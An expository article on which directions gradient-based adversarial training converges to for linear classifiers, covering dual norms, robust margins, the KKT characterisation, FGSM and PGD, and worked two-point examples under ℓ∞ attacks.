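# Which solutions gradient-based adversarial training converges to

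## Adversarial training, margins and implicit bias

Adversarial training fits a classifier so that its answers stay correct under small, deliberate changes to its inputs. At every step, the algorithm replaces each example with the altered copy, within fixed limits, that the current classifier handles worst, and then adjusts the classifier to get these copies right. The method addresses a weakness of ordinary training, which can produce an image classifier that labels a picture correctly but mislabels a copy that a person cannot tell from the original. Researchers call such copies adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a logistic regression model that separated handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. The error rate rose to 99% when they shifted every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, up or down according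 to the sign of the weight on that pixel.

A classifier with more adjustable weights than training examples can often fit those examples perfectly in infinitely many ways, and the same can be true for adversarially altered copies of them. These solutions agree on the training data but differ elsewhere, so it matters which one the algorithm reaches. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, uses the term implicit bias for the tendency of gradient-based training to reach some solutions rather than others when the objective does not distinguish between them. The theory is most complete for linear classifiers, and most of its vocabulary comes from that case.

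### Norms, duals and margins

A linear classifier takes an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, and computes the score $\langle w,x\rangle = \sum_j w_j x_j$, where $w$ is its weight vector. It predicts $+1$ if the score is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. The training set consists of $n$ inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i \in \{-1,+1\}$, so the classifier labels example $i$ correctly exactly when $y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle > 0$. The inputs with score zero form the decision boundary, a hyperplane through the origin. Multiplying $w$ by a positive constant changes no predicted label, so the predictions depend only on the direction of $w$.

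The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. The $\ell_p$ norm of a vector $v$ is $\|v\|_p = (\sum_j |v_j|^p)^{1/p}$. For $p=2$ this is ordinary length, for $p=1$ it is the sum of the absolute entries, and for $p=\infty$ it is the largest absolute entry. An $\ell_\infty$ limit of $\varepsilon$ on an image lets every pixel change by up to $\varepsilon$ at once, whereas an $\ell_2$ limit of $\varepsilon$ restricts the sum of the squared changes over all pixels to at most $\varepsilon^2$.

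Each norm has a dual norm,

$$\|w\|_{p^*} = \max_{\|v\|_p \le 1} \langle w,v\rangle, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1{p^*}=1,$$

which is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can add to the score. The $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms are dual to each other, and $\ell_2$ is its own dual. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack the best $v$ has entries $\pm1$ that copy the signs of $w$, and the gain is the sum of the absolute weights, $\|w\|_1$. Goodfellow and colleagues built their explanation of adversarial examples on this sum. If the weights have average magnitude $m$, a shift of $\varepsilon$ per coordinate moves the score by $\varepsilon m d$, which grows with the number of inputs although no single input moves by more than $\varepsilon$.

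The dual norm also gives the distance from a point to the boundary. To reach the boundary, a perturbation must bring the score from $\langle w,x\rangle$ to zero, and each unit of $\ell_p$ norm can move the score by at most $\|w\|_{p^*}$. The $\ell_p$ distance is therefore $|\langle w,x\rangle| / \|w\|_{p^*}$. Mangasarian (1997), in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, derived the projection onto a plane in closed form for any norm. The support vector machine (SVM) is the classical method for finding a widest-margin separator, and Blanco, Puerto and Rodríguez-Chía (2020), in *On ℓp-Support Vector Machines and Multidimensional Kernels*, use the distance formula to extend it beyond Euclidean distance.

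The $\ell_p$ margin of a classifier that labels every training point correctly is its distance to the closest of them, and $\gamma_p$ is the best margin that any linear classifier attains on the data:

$$\gamma_p(w) = \min_i \frac{y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle}{\|w\|_{p^*}}, \qquad \gamma_p = \max_{w \ne 0} \gamma_p(w).$$

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) uses a two-dimensional dataset whose points nearest the boundary are $(0.5, 1.5)$ and $(1.5, 0.5)$ with label $+1$, and their reflections through the origin with label $-1$. The weight vector $w = (1,1)$ gives $y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle = 2$ for all four points. Its $\ell_2$ norm is $\sqrt2$, so its $\ell_2$ margin is $2/\sqrt2 = \sqrt2$. Its $\ell_1$ norm is 2, so its $\ell_\infty$ margin is $2/2 = 1$. An attacker who can shift each coordinate by up to 1 can therefore move $(0.5,1.5)$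 to $(-0.5,0.5)$, which lies exactly on the boundary. The same direction maximizes both margins here only because the data are symmetric.

### The objective and its closed form

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

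Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of any model and $L$ for its loss, a number that is large when the model is wrong. The attacker solves the inner problem and the trainer solves the outer one. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s. The objective is useful for security because it bounds the average loss under every permitted attack. If its value is close to zero, no perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ fools the model on the data being averaged over, whichever algorithm an attacker uses to search for one. In practice the average runs over a finite training set, since the true distribution is unknown, so this guarantee covers only the training points.

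For a neural network the inner maximisation has no known formula. For a linear classifier it takes two lines. Take the exponential loss, $\exp(-y\langle w,x\rangle)$, which is the standard choice in this theory because it is easy to manipulate. Then

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} \exp\big(-y\langle w,x+\delta\rangle\big) = \exp\Big(-y\langle w,x\rangle + \max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} \big(-y\langle w,\delta\rangle\big)\Big) = \exp\big(-y\langle w,x\rangle + \varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}\big).$$

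The first equality holds for two reasons. The score is linear, so $\delta$ contributes a separate term, and the exponential is increasing, so maximising the loss means maximising its exponent. The second equality is the definition of the dual norm, scaled by $\varepsilon$. The factor $-y$ does not change the maximum, since the ball of allowed perturbations contains $-\delta$ whenever it contains $\delta$. In the example above, with $w=(1,1)$ and an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.5, the loss on $(0.5,1.5)$ rises from $e^{-2}\approx 0.14$ to $e^{-1}\approx 0.37$.

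The worst perturbation also has a closed form. It is $-y\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ under an $\ell_\infty$ limit and $-y\varepsilon\, w/\|w\|_2$ under an $\ell_2$ limit. Under an $\ell_1$ limit, it changes only a coordinate with the largest absolute weight, by the full $\varepsilon$. None of these perturbations depends on $x$, so all positive examples move by the same vector and all negative examples move by its opposite. The adversarial loss over the whole training set is therefore the clean loss multiplied by $e^{\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}}$.

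The logistic loss, $\log(1+\exp(-y\langle w,x\rangle))$, behaves the same way, with $\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}$ added to the exponent. Goodfellow and colleagues derived this version for $\ell_\infty$ attacks in 2014, although their printed formula multiplies the added term by the label, which is correct only for positive examples. They compared it with weight decay, which adds a multiple of a norm of the weights to the training loss. Weight decay penalizes large weights however well the model is doing, whereas the adversarial term is inside the loss and loses its influence once the model classifies the perturbed points with confidence. This difference showed in their networks for handwritten digits, where adversarial training worked well with $\varepsilon=0.25$, while $\ell_1$ weight decay on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the model stuck above 5% training error.

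### Perturb, then descend

Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, state the resulting algorithm for linear classifiers. Starting from $w=0$, each iteration with step size $\eta$ does two things:

1. Perturb: find the vector $v$ with $\|v\|_p\le1$ that maximises $\langle w,v\rangle$, and replace every input by $\tilde x_i = x_i - y_i\varepsilon v$.
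2. Descend: treat the perturbed inputs as ordinary data and take one gradient step on them, $w \leftarrow w + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i \exp(-y_i\langle w,\tilde x_i\rangle)\, y_i\tilde x_i$.

At $w=0$ every perturbation has the same effect, namely none, so Li and colleagues use the clean inputs for the first step.

For the linear model, the second step uses the correct gradient even though it ignores the perturbation's dependence on $w$. The gradient of the dual norm is the maximising vector $v$ wherever that vector is unique, so differentiating the exponent $-y\langle w,x\rangle+\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}$ with respect to $w$ gives $-yx+\varepsilon v$. This equals $-y\tilde x$, which is what the second step uses.

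For general models, Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, which shows that the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the loss at the worst perturbation, provided that perturbation is unique and the loss is smooth in the weights. They also claim a descent direction when several perturbations tie for worst, but their proof only bounds the slope in the uphill direction, which does not determine the downhill slope when there are ties. Networks break the theorem's other assumptions, because their loss has kinks and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. Support for the procedure in networks is mainly experimental, in that the adversarial training loss falls steadily.

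Where no closed form exists, two procedures stand in for the exact worst perturbation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of full size along the signs of the loss gradient with respect to the input:

$$x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

This single step would be the optimal $\ell_\infty$ attack if the loss were linear in the input, and it is optimal for logistic regression. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. It recomputes the gradient after each one and moves any point that has left the allowed ball back to the nearest point inside. It usually starts from a random point in the ball. For CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour images, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 inside a ball of radius 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

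The choice between the two can decide whether training works at all. A wide network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples classified 95.1% of FGSM-perturbed test images correctly, but 0.0% of PGD-perturbed ones. It had learned to resist only FGSM's approximation of the worst-case perturbation. PGD appears to be a much better approximation. When they restarted it from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence about gradient-based attacks, but it doesn't rule out a rare and much worse perturbation that gradients fail to find.

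### Why only the direction settles

If the training data are linearly separable, some linear classifier labels every example correctly. Scaling up its weights increases every $y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle$ and shrinks every loss term $\exp(-y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle)$ towards zero, but no finite $w$ makes any term exactly zero. The loss therefore has no minimiser, and an algorithm that drives it towards zero must send the weights to infinity.

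The adversarial loss behaves the same way up to a threshold radius. Write $w = a u$ with $\|u\|_{p^*}=1$ and $a>0$, so that the adversarial loss on example $i$ is $\exp(-a\,(y_i\langle u,x_i\rangle - \varepsilon))$. If $\varepsilon<\gamma_p$, some direction $u$ makes $y_i\langle u,x_i\rangle - \varepsilon$ positive for every $i$, and the loss tends to zero as $a$ grows. The data are then robustly separable, meaning that a single linear classifier is correct on every training point and throughout its perturbation ball. If $\varepsilon>\gamma_p$, that quantity is negative for at least one example in every direction, so the loss diverges as $a$ grows and the minimum is at a finite $w$. Li and colleagues prove both results, and add that above the threshold adversarial training amounts to clean training with an explicit penalty on $\|w\|_{p^*}$. Implicit bias is therefore a question about radii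 below $\gamma_p$, where many classifiers drive the loss to zero and no penalty selects among them.

With clean data, the case $\varepsilon=0$, Soudry and colleagues answered it. For any linearly separable dataset, any starting point and any sufficiently small constant step size, gradient descent on the exponential or logistic loss produces weights of the form

$$w(t) = \hat w\,\log t + \rho(t),$$

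where $\hat w$ is the shortest vector in $\ell_2$ norm that satisfies $y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle\ge1$ for every $i$. This is the solution of the hard-margin SVM, and its direction is the one with the largest $\ell_2$ margin. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset, and in the exceptional cases it grows no faster than $\log\log t$. Dividing $w(t)$ by its length, one finds directional convergence to the maximum $\ell_2$-margin classifier, although neither a norm nor a margin appears anywhere in the objective.

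Gradient descent converges to the SVM direction because the gradient is a sum of the training points weighted by $\exp(-y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle)$. Once $w$ is large, the points with the smallest margins dominate this sum exponentially. Each step then adds to $w$ a positive combination of these points, the support vectors, with negative examples flipped in sign. A limit direction built only from support vectors, all at equal distance from the boundary, satisfies the optimality conditions of the SVM problem. The norm of $w$ grows only logarithmically because the gradient shrinks as $w$ grows. If $w$ is roughly $g(t)\,\hat w$, the gradient has size of order $e^{-g(t)}$, so $g$ grows at rate $e^{-g}$, which gives $g(t)=\log t$ up to a constant.

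A bounded remainder divided by $\log t$ leaves a directional error of order $1/\log t$, while the loss falls like $1/t$. Halving a bound of the form $1/\log t$ requires squaring the number of steps, for instance going from a million to a trillion. *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis* includes a matching lower bound for constant step sizes, so the slow rate is not an artefact of the proof. The slow rate is less of a problem for accuracy, since Vardi reports a result by Ohad Shamir that gradient descent much earlier attains a large enough margin on enough of the data to generalise well.

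Soudry and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a convolutional network on CIFAR10. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003 and the validation error fell from 9.1% to 8.9%, while the validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18. The linear theory predicts this rise because growing weights increase the confidence of the remaining wrong predictions. But the improvement in error is slight, and the theorem does not cover networks whose layers all train together. A weaker margin result holds for homogeneous networks, whose output scales as a fixed power of the weights' overall scale.

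The result requires a loss with an exponential tail. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, show that gradient descent does not reach the maximum $\ell_2$-margin direction under losses with heavier tails, such as polynomial ones. The result also depends on the optimiser. In the experiments of Soudry and colleagues, momentum did not change the limit, but Adam, which rescales each coordinate's step, reached a different separator. If an intercept is added in the usual way, by appending a constant 1 to each input, the limit maximises the margin in the extended space, which penalises the intercept along with the weights.

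Adversarial training changes this account only by multiplying the clean loss by $e^{\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}}$. This factor depends on the attack norm and grows with the weights, while the clean loss goes to zero as the weights grow. When the perturbations change with the weights at every step, does gradient descent still converge to the maximum $\ell_2$-margin classifier, or does it converge to the robust max-margin direction? Does it still need exponentially many steps?

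## The direction the weights converge to in a linear classifier

For $\ell_2$-bounded attacks, gradient descent on the adversarial loss converges to the same direction as clean training. For other attack norms, it usually converges to a different direction, which depends on both the norm and the radius $\varepsilon$. Both statements apply to radii below $\gamma_p$, because the weights grow without bound only at those radii.

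### Either side of the threshold radius

Write $z_i = y_i x_i$ for a training input with its sign flipped when the label is negative, so that a classifier is correct on example $i$ exactly when $\langle w,z_i\rangle>0$. The average adversarial loss is then

$$L_\varepsilon(w)=\frac1n\sum_i \exp\big(-\langle w,z_i\rangle+\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}\big).$$

This loss has no minimiser below $\gamma_p$ and a finite minimiser, $\hat w$, above it. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent Based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2020), the published version of their 2019 paper, proves that $\hat w$ also solves a clean training problem with a penalty.

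The proof starts from the gradient, which vanishes at $\hat w$:

$$\frac1n\sum_i \exp\big(-\langle \hat w,z_i\rangle+\varepsilon\|\hat w\|_{p^*}\big)\,(-z_i+\varepsilon v)=0.$$

Here $v$ is the unit attack direction, a vector with $\|v\|_p\le1$ and $\langle v,\hat w\rangle=\|\hat w\|_{p^*}$. The factor $e^{\varepsilon\|\hat w\|_{p^*}}$ appears in every term and cancels. What remains is the optimality condition of

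$$\min_w\ \frac1n\sum_i e^{-\langle w,z_i\rangle}+\lambda\|w\|_{p^*},\qquad \lambda=\varepsilon\cdot\frac1n\sum_i e^{-\langle\hat w,z_i\rangle}.$$

The penalty coefficient is the radius times the clean loss at the solution. (The printed proposition has argmax where it means a minimum, and the formula for $\lambda$ in its proof keeps the factor that should cancel.)

A dataset with one input coordinate and two examples, $z_1=1$ and $z_2=3$, shows how the two regimes join. Here $\gamma_p=1$ for every $p$. For radii between 1 and 2, the minimiser is $\hat w=\tfrac12\ln\frac{3-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon-1}$. At $\varepsilon=1.5$, the weight is $\hat w\approx0.55$ and the equivalent penalty is $\lambda\approx0.58$. As $\varepsilon$ falls towards 1, the weight goes to infinity and the penalty goes to zero. At $\varepsilon=2$ the weight reaches zero, and it stays there for every larger radius. In any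 dimension, the weights are all zero once $\varepsilon$ is at least the $\ell_p$ norm of the average of the $z_i$, because the dual-norm term then rises from the origin at least as fast as the clean loss can fall.

The proposition does not cover the case $\varepsilon=\gamma_p$, where the loss neither reaches zero nor goes to infinity in every direction. It also states that the finite minimiser is unique, which can be false for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. If two coordinates are identical in every input, a positive weight can be split between them into any two nonnegative parts without changing the scores or the $\ell_1$ norm.

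Xu, Caramanis and Mannor found a link between robustness and regularisation in 2009, before adversarial training, for the SVM and for the Lasso, which is least-squares regression with an $\ell_1$ penalty. Li and colleagues credit that work but note that its regularised problems always have a finite minimiser, whereas the adversarial loss has one only when the radius is large enough. The reason for the difference can be seen in regression with the squared loss, where the worst perturbation of an example raises its loss to $(|y-\langle w,x\rangle|+\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*})^2$. The $\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}$ term grows with the norm of the weights at any positive radius, so regression has no threshold. In classification, larger weights keep lowering the loss on every correctly classified example, and when the radius is below $\gamma_p$, this reduction outweighs the increase caused by the attack.

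No penalised problem is equivalent to adversarial training below the threshold, because any $\lambda>0$ gives a finite solution. Explaining which direction the weights converge to therefore requires analysing the gradient steps.

### Optimality conditions from the gradient steps

Define the worst-case score of example $i$ as $m_i(w)=\langle w,z_i\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}$. This is the lowest score that the attacker can force on it, counted as positive when the classifier is right. A step of adversarial training from $w_t$ adds

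$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i e^{-m_i(w_t)}\,(z_i-\varepsilon v_t),$$

where $v_t$ is the unit attack direction for $w_t$. All the coefficients are positive. Starting from zero, the weights are therefore always a positive combination, or conic combination, of perturbed examples.

Suppose now that $w_t$ converges in direction to some $u$. The vector $v_t$ depends only on the direction of $w_t$, so it settles down too, at least where the dual norm has no kink. As in clean training, the weights keep growing, and the examples with the lowest score, here the lowest worst-case score, come to dominate the sum. After rescaling so that this lowest score equals 1, the limit satisfies

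$$w=\sum_i\alpha_i\,(z_i-\varepsilon v),\qquad \alpha_i\ge0,\qquad m_i(w)\ge1,\qquad \alpha_i>0\ \text{only if}\ m_i(w)=1.$$

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the first-order conditions for a constrained minimum, of the problem

$$\min_w\ \tfrac12\|w\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle\ \ge\ 1+\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}\ \text{ for every } i.$$

Although a KKT point need not be a minimum in general, this problem is convex with a strictly convex objective, so its only KKT point is its minimizer, $\hat w_\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0$ the problem is the hard-margin SVM of clean training.

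The attack determines the dual norm in the constraint, while the $\ell_2$ norm in the objective comes from gradient descent, whose steps add perturbed examples together as ordinary vectors. A different update method changes the objective. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* that steepest descent in an $\ell_r$ norm leads to the solution of smallest $\ell_r$ norm instead.

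### Three readings of the same solution

The constraint $y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle\ge1+\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}$ holds exactly when $y_i\langle w,x_i+\delta\rangle\ge1$ for every $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$. So $\hat w_\varepsilon$ is the SVM solution for an infinite dataset in which an $\ell_p$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ replaces each training point. The ball is a cube for $\ell_\infty$ and round for $\ell_2$. The solution maximizes the Euclidean distance from the decision boundary to the nearest ball.

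Rescaling to unit length turns the same problem into the maximisation of a margin:

$$u_\varepsilon=\arg\max_{\|u\|_2=1}\ \min_i\ \min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ y_i\langle u,x_i+\delta\rangle,\qquad \gamma_{2,p}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{\|\hat w_\varepsilon\|_2}.$$

Here $\gamma_{2,p}(\varepsilon)$ is the value of the maximum, and the robust max-margin direction $u_\varepsilon$ is the unit vector whose lowest score over all perturbed training points is as high as possible. *Faster Margin Maximization Rates for Generic and Adversarially Robust Optimization Methods* (2023) calls $\gamma_{2,p}(\varepsilon)$ the mix-norm margin of the dataset. This margin is positive exactly when $\varepsilon<\gamma_p$, so the direction makes sense exactly when the data are robustly separable.

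There is also a reading that refers to clean data only. Li and colleagues show that, for some coefficient $\kappa\ge0$ depending on $\varepsilon$, the limit has the same direction as the solution of

$$\min_w\ \|w\|_2+\kappa\|w\|_{p^*}\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle\ge1\ \text{ for every } i.$$

The sum of the two norms is also a norm, so the limit is an ordinary maximum-margin classifier on the unperturbed points, for a distance that mixes the Euclidean distance with the attack's distance.

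The KKT conditions give the coefficient explicitly. Taking the inner product of the first condition with $\hat w_\varepsilon$ gives $\|\hat w_\varepsilon\|_2^2=\sum_i\alpha_i m_i(\hat w_\varepsilon)=\sum_i\alpha_i$. Substituting this sum back and dividing by $\|\hat w_\varepsilon\|_2$ gives

$$\frac{\hat w_\varepsilon}{\|\hat w_\varepsilon\|_2}+\varepsilon\|\hat w_\varepsilon\|_2\,v=\frac{1}{\|\hat w_\varepsilon\|_2}\sum_i\alpha_i z_i.$$

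The left side is a gradient of the mixed norm with

$$\kappa=\varepsilon\|\hat w_\varepsilon\|_2=\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma_{2,p}(\varepsilon)}.$$

As $\varepsilon$ rises from 0 to $\gamma_p$, the worst-case margin shrinks to zero and $\kappa$ climbs from zero to infinity.

### Why the weights do converge in this direction

The KKT derivation assumed that the direction of the weights has a limit. Li and colleagues prove that it does for attack norms strictly between $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$, by comparing how far the weights move with how much the loss falls.

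1. By the definition of $\gamma_{2,p}(\varepsilon)$, every permitted perturbation of every example leaves it with a score of at least $\gamma_{2,p}(\varepsilon)$ under $u_\varepsilon$. The negative gradient is a positive combination of perturbed examples, so its component along $u_\varepsilon$ is at least $\gamma_{2,p}(\varepsilon)L_\varepsilon(w)$. The length of the gradient is at least as large.
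2. A sufficiently small gradient step lowers the loss by about $\eta\|\nabla L_\varepsilon\|_2^2$. As a fraction of the current loss, this is at least $\gamma_{2,p}(\varepsilon)$ times $\eta\|\nabla L_\varepsilon\|_2$, and $\eta\|\nabla L_\varepsilon\|_2$ is the distance that the weights move in the step.
3. Multiplying these decreases together, the loss after a path of total length $\ell$ is at most a constant times $e^{-\gamma_{2,p}(\varepsilon)\,\ell}$. The errors from finite step sizes add up to a bounded amount.
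4. The path is at least as long as the straight line from the origin, so $\ell\ge\|w_t\|_2$. Since a small average loss forces every example's loss to be small, every worst-case score is at least $\gamma_{2,p}(\varepsilon)\|w_t\|_2$ minus a constant.
5. Dividing by $\|w_t\|_2$, which goes to infinity, the worst-case margin of the normalised weights tends to at least $\gamma_{2,p}(\varepsilon)$. That is the largest possible value, and only $u_\varepsilon$ attains it.

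The argument works because gradient descent brings the loss within a constant factor of the lower bound for a weight vector of the same length. For length $R$, this bound is $e^{-\gamma_{2,p}(\varepsilon)R}/n$, since some example has a worst-case score of at most $\gamma_{2,p}(\varepsilon)R$.

The theorem has two limitations. For inputs of $\ell_2$ norm at most 1, the step size it permits shrinks roughly like $e^{-\varepsilon\sqrt d}$ in the input dimension $d$. It also does not directly cover $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the most common kind in practice, because their dual norm, $\|w\|_1$, is not differentiable wherever a weight is zero. Li and colleagues replace each $|w_j|$ with $\sqrt{w_j^2+\mu}$ for a small $\mu>0$, prove convergence for this smoothed attack, and show that its limit direction approaches $u_\varepsilon$ as $\mu$ goes to zero. This strongly supports the same conclusion for the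 algorithm used in practice, which has $\mu=0$ from the start, but does not prove it.

Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, remove both limitations. For the logistic loss and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, they prove that the weights converge in direction to $u_\varepsilon$ on every robustly separable dataset, for any constant step size. Their proof splits $w_t$ into a component along $u_\varepsilon$ and a remainder perpendicular to it. The perturbed support vectors, weighted by their multipliers, add up to a multiple of $u_\varepsilon$, so at least one with a positive multiplier has a zero or negative inner product with the remainder. The loss on that example keeps pushing the weights along $u_\varepsilon$, so this component keeps growing. The remainder also grows on some datasets, but much more slowly, and its share of $w_t$ vanishes. How fast this share vanishes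 determines the speed of convergence.

### How the radius moves the direction

Training against $\ell_p$ attacks does not always find the classifier with the largest $\ell_p$ margin. Li and colleagues give a counterexample with the point $(10,1)$, labelled $+1$, and its reflection through the origin, labelled $-1$, under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 0.5. The direction with the largest $\ell_\infty$ margin is $(1,0)$, and the direction with the largest $\ell_2$ margin is proportional to $(10,1)$. Adversarial training converges to a direction between them, proportional to $(19,1)$.

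For $\ell_2$ attacks, the weights converge to the clean SVM direction at every radius $\varepsilon$ below $\gamma_2$. The dual of the $\ell_2$ norm is again $\ell_2$, so the attack reduces the margin of every unit weight vector by the same amount $\varepsilon$, and the vector with the largest clean margin also has the largest robust margin.

For other attack norms, the $\ell_p$ margin of the limit has a simple formula:

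$$\gamma_p(u_\varepsilon)=\varepsilon+\frac{\gamma_{2,p}(\varepsilon)}{\|u_\varepsilon\|_{p^*}}.$$

The second term is positive, so the trained classifier has an $\ell_p$ margin larger than $\varepsilon$ and withstands somewhat larger attacks on its training points than those it trained against. The margin cannot exceed $\gamma_p$, so as $\varepsilon$ approaches $\gamma_p$, the limit approaches a direction with the largest $\ell_p$ margin. If several directions tie, as they can for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the limit approaches the one with the largest $\ell_2$ margin among them.

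Between these extremes, increasing the training radius never reduces the $\ell_p$ margin of the limit and never increases its $\ell_2$ margin. A larger $\kappa$ puts more weight on the dual norm relative to the $\ell_2$ norm in the mixed-norm problem, so the solution's dual norm never rises and its $\ell_2$ norm never falls. With the lowest clean score fixed at 1, the $\ell_p$ and $\ell_2$ margins are the reciprocals of these norms.

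The support vectors determine how large the attack radius must be before the limit direction starts to change. If there are as many linearly independent support vectors as input dimensions, all with positive multipliers, they still tie for the lowest score at a small radius, because the attack subtracts the same amount from each of them. These ties fully determine the direction, so it doesn't change. The four-point dataset of Soudry and colleagues behaves this way at every radius up to its threshold. The claim by Li and colleagues that any perturbation, however small, changes the implicit bias is therefore too strong, and their own numerical experiment with linear classifiers is an exception. They ran adversarial training on four points in the plane for 500,000 iterations, with $\ell_\infty$ attacks of radius 0.5, and measured convergence to $(0,1)$. But $(0,1)$ is also the clean SVM direction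 for those points and the direction with the largest $\ell_\infty$ margin. The experiment supports convergence, but it doesn't show which of the three candidate directions training converges to in general, because they coincide on this dataset.

With fewer training examples than input dimensions, the support vectors can't determine the direction in this way, so the limit generally changes for any positive $\varepsilon$. Implicit bias also matters most in this setting, because many classifiers fit the data.

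Getting the largest possible $\ell_p$ margin from adversarial training therefore requires knowing $\gamma_p$, or something close to it, in advance. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) deliberately gave adversarial training this advantage in experiments on random Gaussian points. With the radius set to the largest feasible value, training converged to the maximally robust classifier. A smaller radius gives a compromise between that classifier and the one from clean training.

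### Two points under an ℓ∞ attack

Two points are enough to show the whole movement. Let $x_1=(\tfrac12,\tfrac14)$ and $x_2=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, both labelled $+1$. No linear classifier through the origin has an $\ell_\infty$ margin above 0.5 on these points, because an attacker with that radius can move $x_1$ to $(0,0)$, where every such classifier scores zero. The direction $(1,0)$ attains 0.5, so the maximum margin is $\gamma_\infty=0.5$.

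The limit at any smaller radius follows from two inequalities applied to $x_1$ alone. For any $w$,

$$\langle w,x_1\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_1\ \le\ \sum_j (|x_{1j}|-\varepsilon)_+\,|w_j|\ \le\ \|s\|_2\,\|w\|_2,\qquad s_j=(|x_{1j}|-\varepsilon)_+.$$

The subscript $+$ means that negative values become zero. The vector $s$ is the soft-thresholded version of $x_1$, which moves each coordinate toward zero by $\varepsilon$, stopping at zero. Equality holds throughout when $w$ is a positive multiple of $s$. Since $x_2$ is at least as large as $x_1$ in both coordinates and $s$ has no negative entries, $x_2$ scores at least as high as $x_1$ under $s$ and imposes no further limit. So $u_\varepsilon=s/\|s\|_2$.

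| Training radius $\varepsilon$ | Limit direction, up to scale | $\ell_\infty$ margin | $\ell_2$ margin | Mixing coefficient $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.417 | 0.559 | 0 |
| 0.1 | (0.4, 0.15) | 0.432 | 0.556 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | (0.3, 0.05) | 0.464 | 0.534 | 0.66 |
| 0.25 | (1, 0) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 0.4 | (1, 0) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 4 |

To check one entry, at $\varepsilon=0.1$ the limit gives $x_1$ a score of $0.5\cdot0.4+0.25\cdot0.15=0.2375$. Dividing by the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights, 0.55, gives about 0.432. The direction reaches $(1,0)$ at $\varepsilon=0.25$, halfway to the threshold, and stays there as $\varepsilon$ increases.

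Following the training steps gives the same answer. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the first step uses the clean points and makes both weights positive. From then on, the attack subtracts 0.1 from both coordinates of both points, giving $(0.4,0.15)$ and $(0.4,0.4)$. Every later step adds positive multiples of these two vectors, so the weights stay positive and the attack never changes. Adversarial training is then the same as clean training on these two fixed points, so by the theorem of Soudry and colleagues, the weights converge to the direction with the largest $\ell_2$ margin. This direction points from the origin to the closest point on the segment between the two points, which is the endpoint $(0.4,0.15)$.

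As $\varepsilon$ grows, this vertical segment slides down and to the left. At $\varepsilon=0.25$ its lower end touches the horizontal axis, and the nearest spot is $(0.25,0)$. Feng and Paudice analyse this case in detail because $x_2$ then ties with $x_1$ for the lowest worst-case score but has multiplier zero, which makes convergence to the limit especially slow. At larger radii the segment crosses the axis, and the nearest spot stays on the axis.

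The second weight need not go to zero. At $\varepsilon=0.3$ the perturbed points are $(0.2,-0.05)$ and $(0.2,0.2)$, which push the second weight down and up respectively. Under the exponential loss, with small steps, the two pushes balance when $0.05\,e^{0.05w_2}=0.2\,e^{-0.2w_2}$, which gives $w_2=4\ln4\approx5.5$. The first weight grows without bound, so the direction still tends to $(1,0)$. At $\varepsilon=0.4$ the perturbed points are $(0.1,-0.15)$ and $(0.1,0.1)$, and the downward push is stronger even at $w_2=0$. When the second weight turns negative, the attack instead adds 0.4 to the second coordinate, which pushes the weight back up. The second weight then oscillates around zero, in swings that shrink as the gradient does.

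At $\varepsilon=0.5$, the lowest loss is 1, and every vector $(a,0)$ with $a\ge0$ attains it. Above 0.5, the zero vector is the only minimiser. This dataset has no range of radii with a finite nonzero solution, because the average of the two points also has $\ell_\infty$ norm 0.5.

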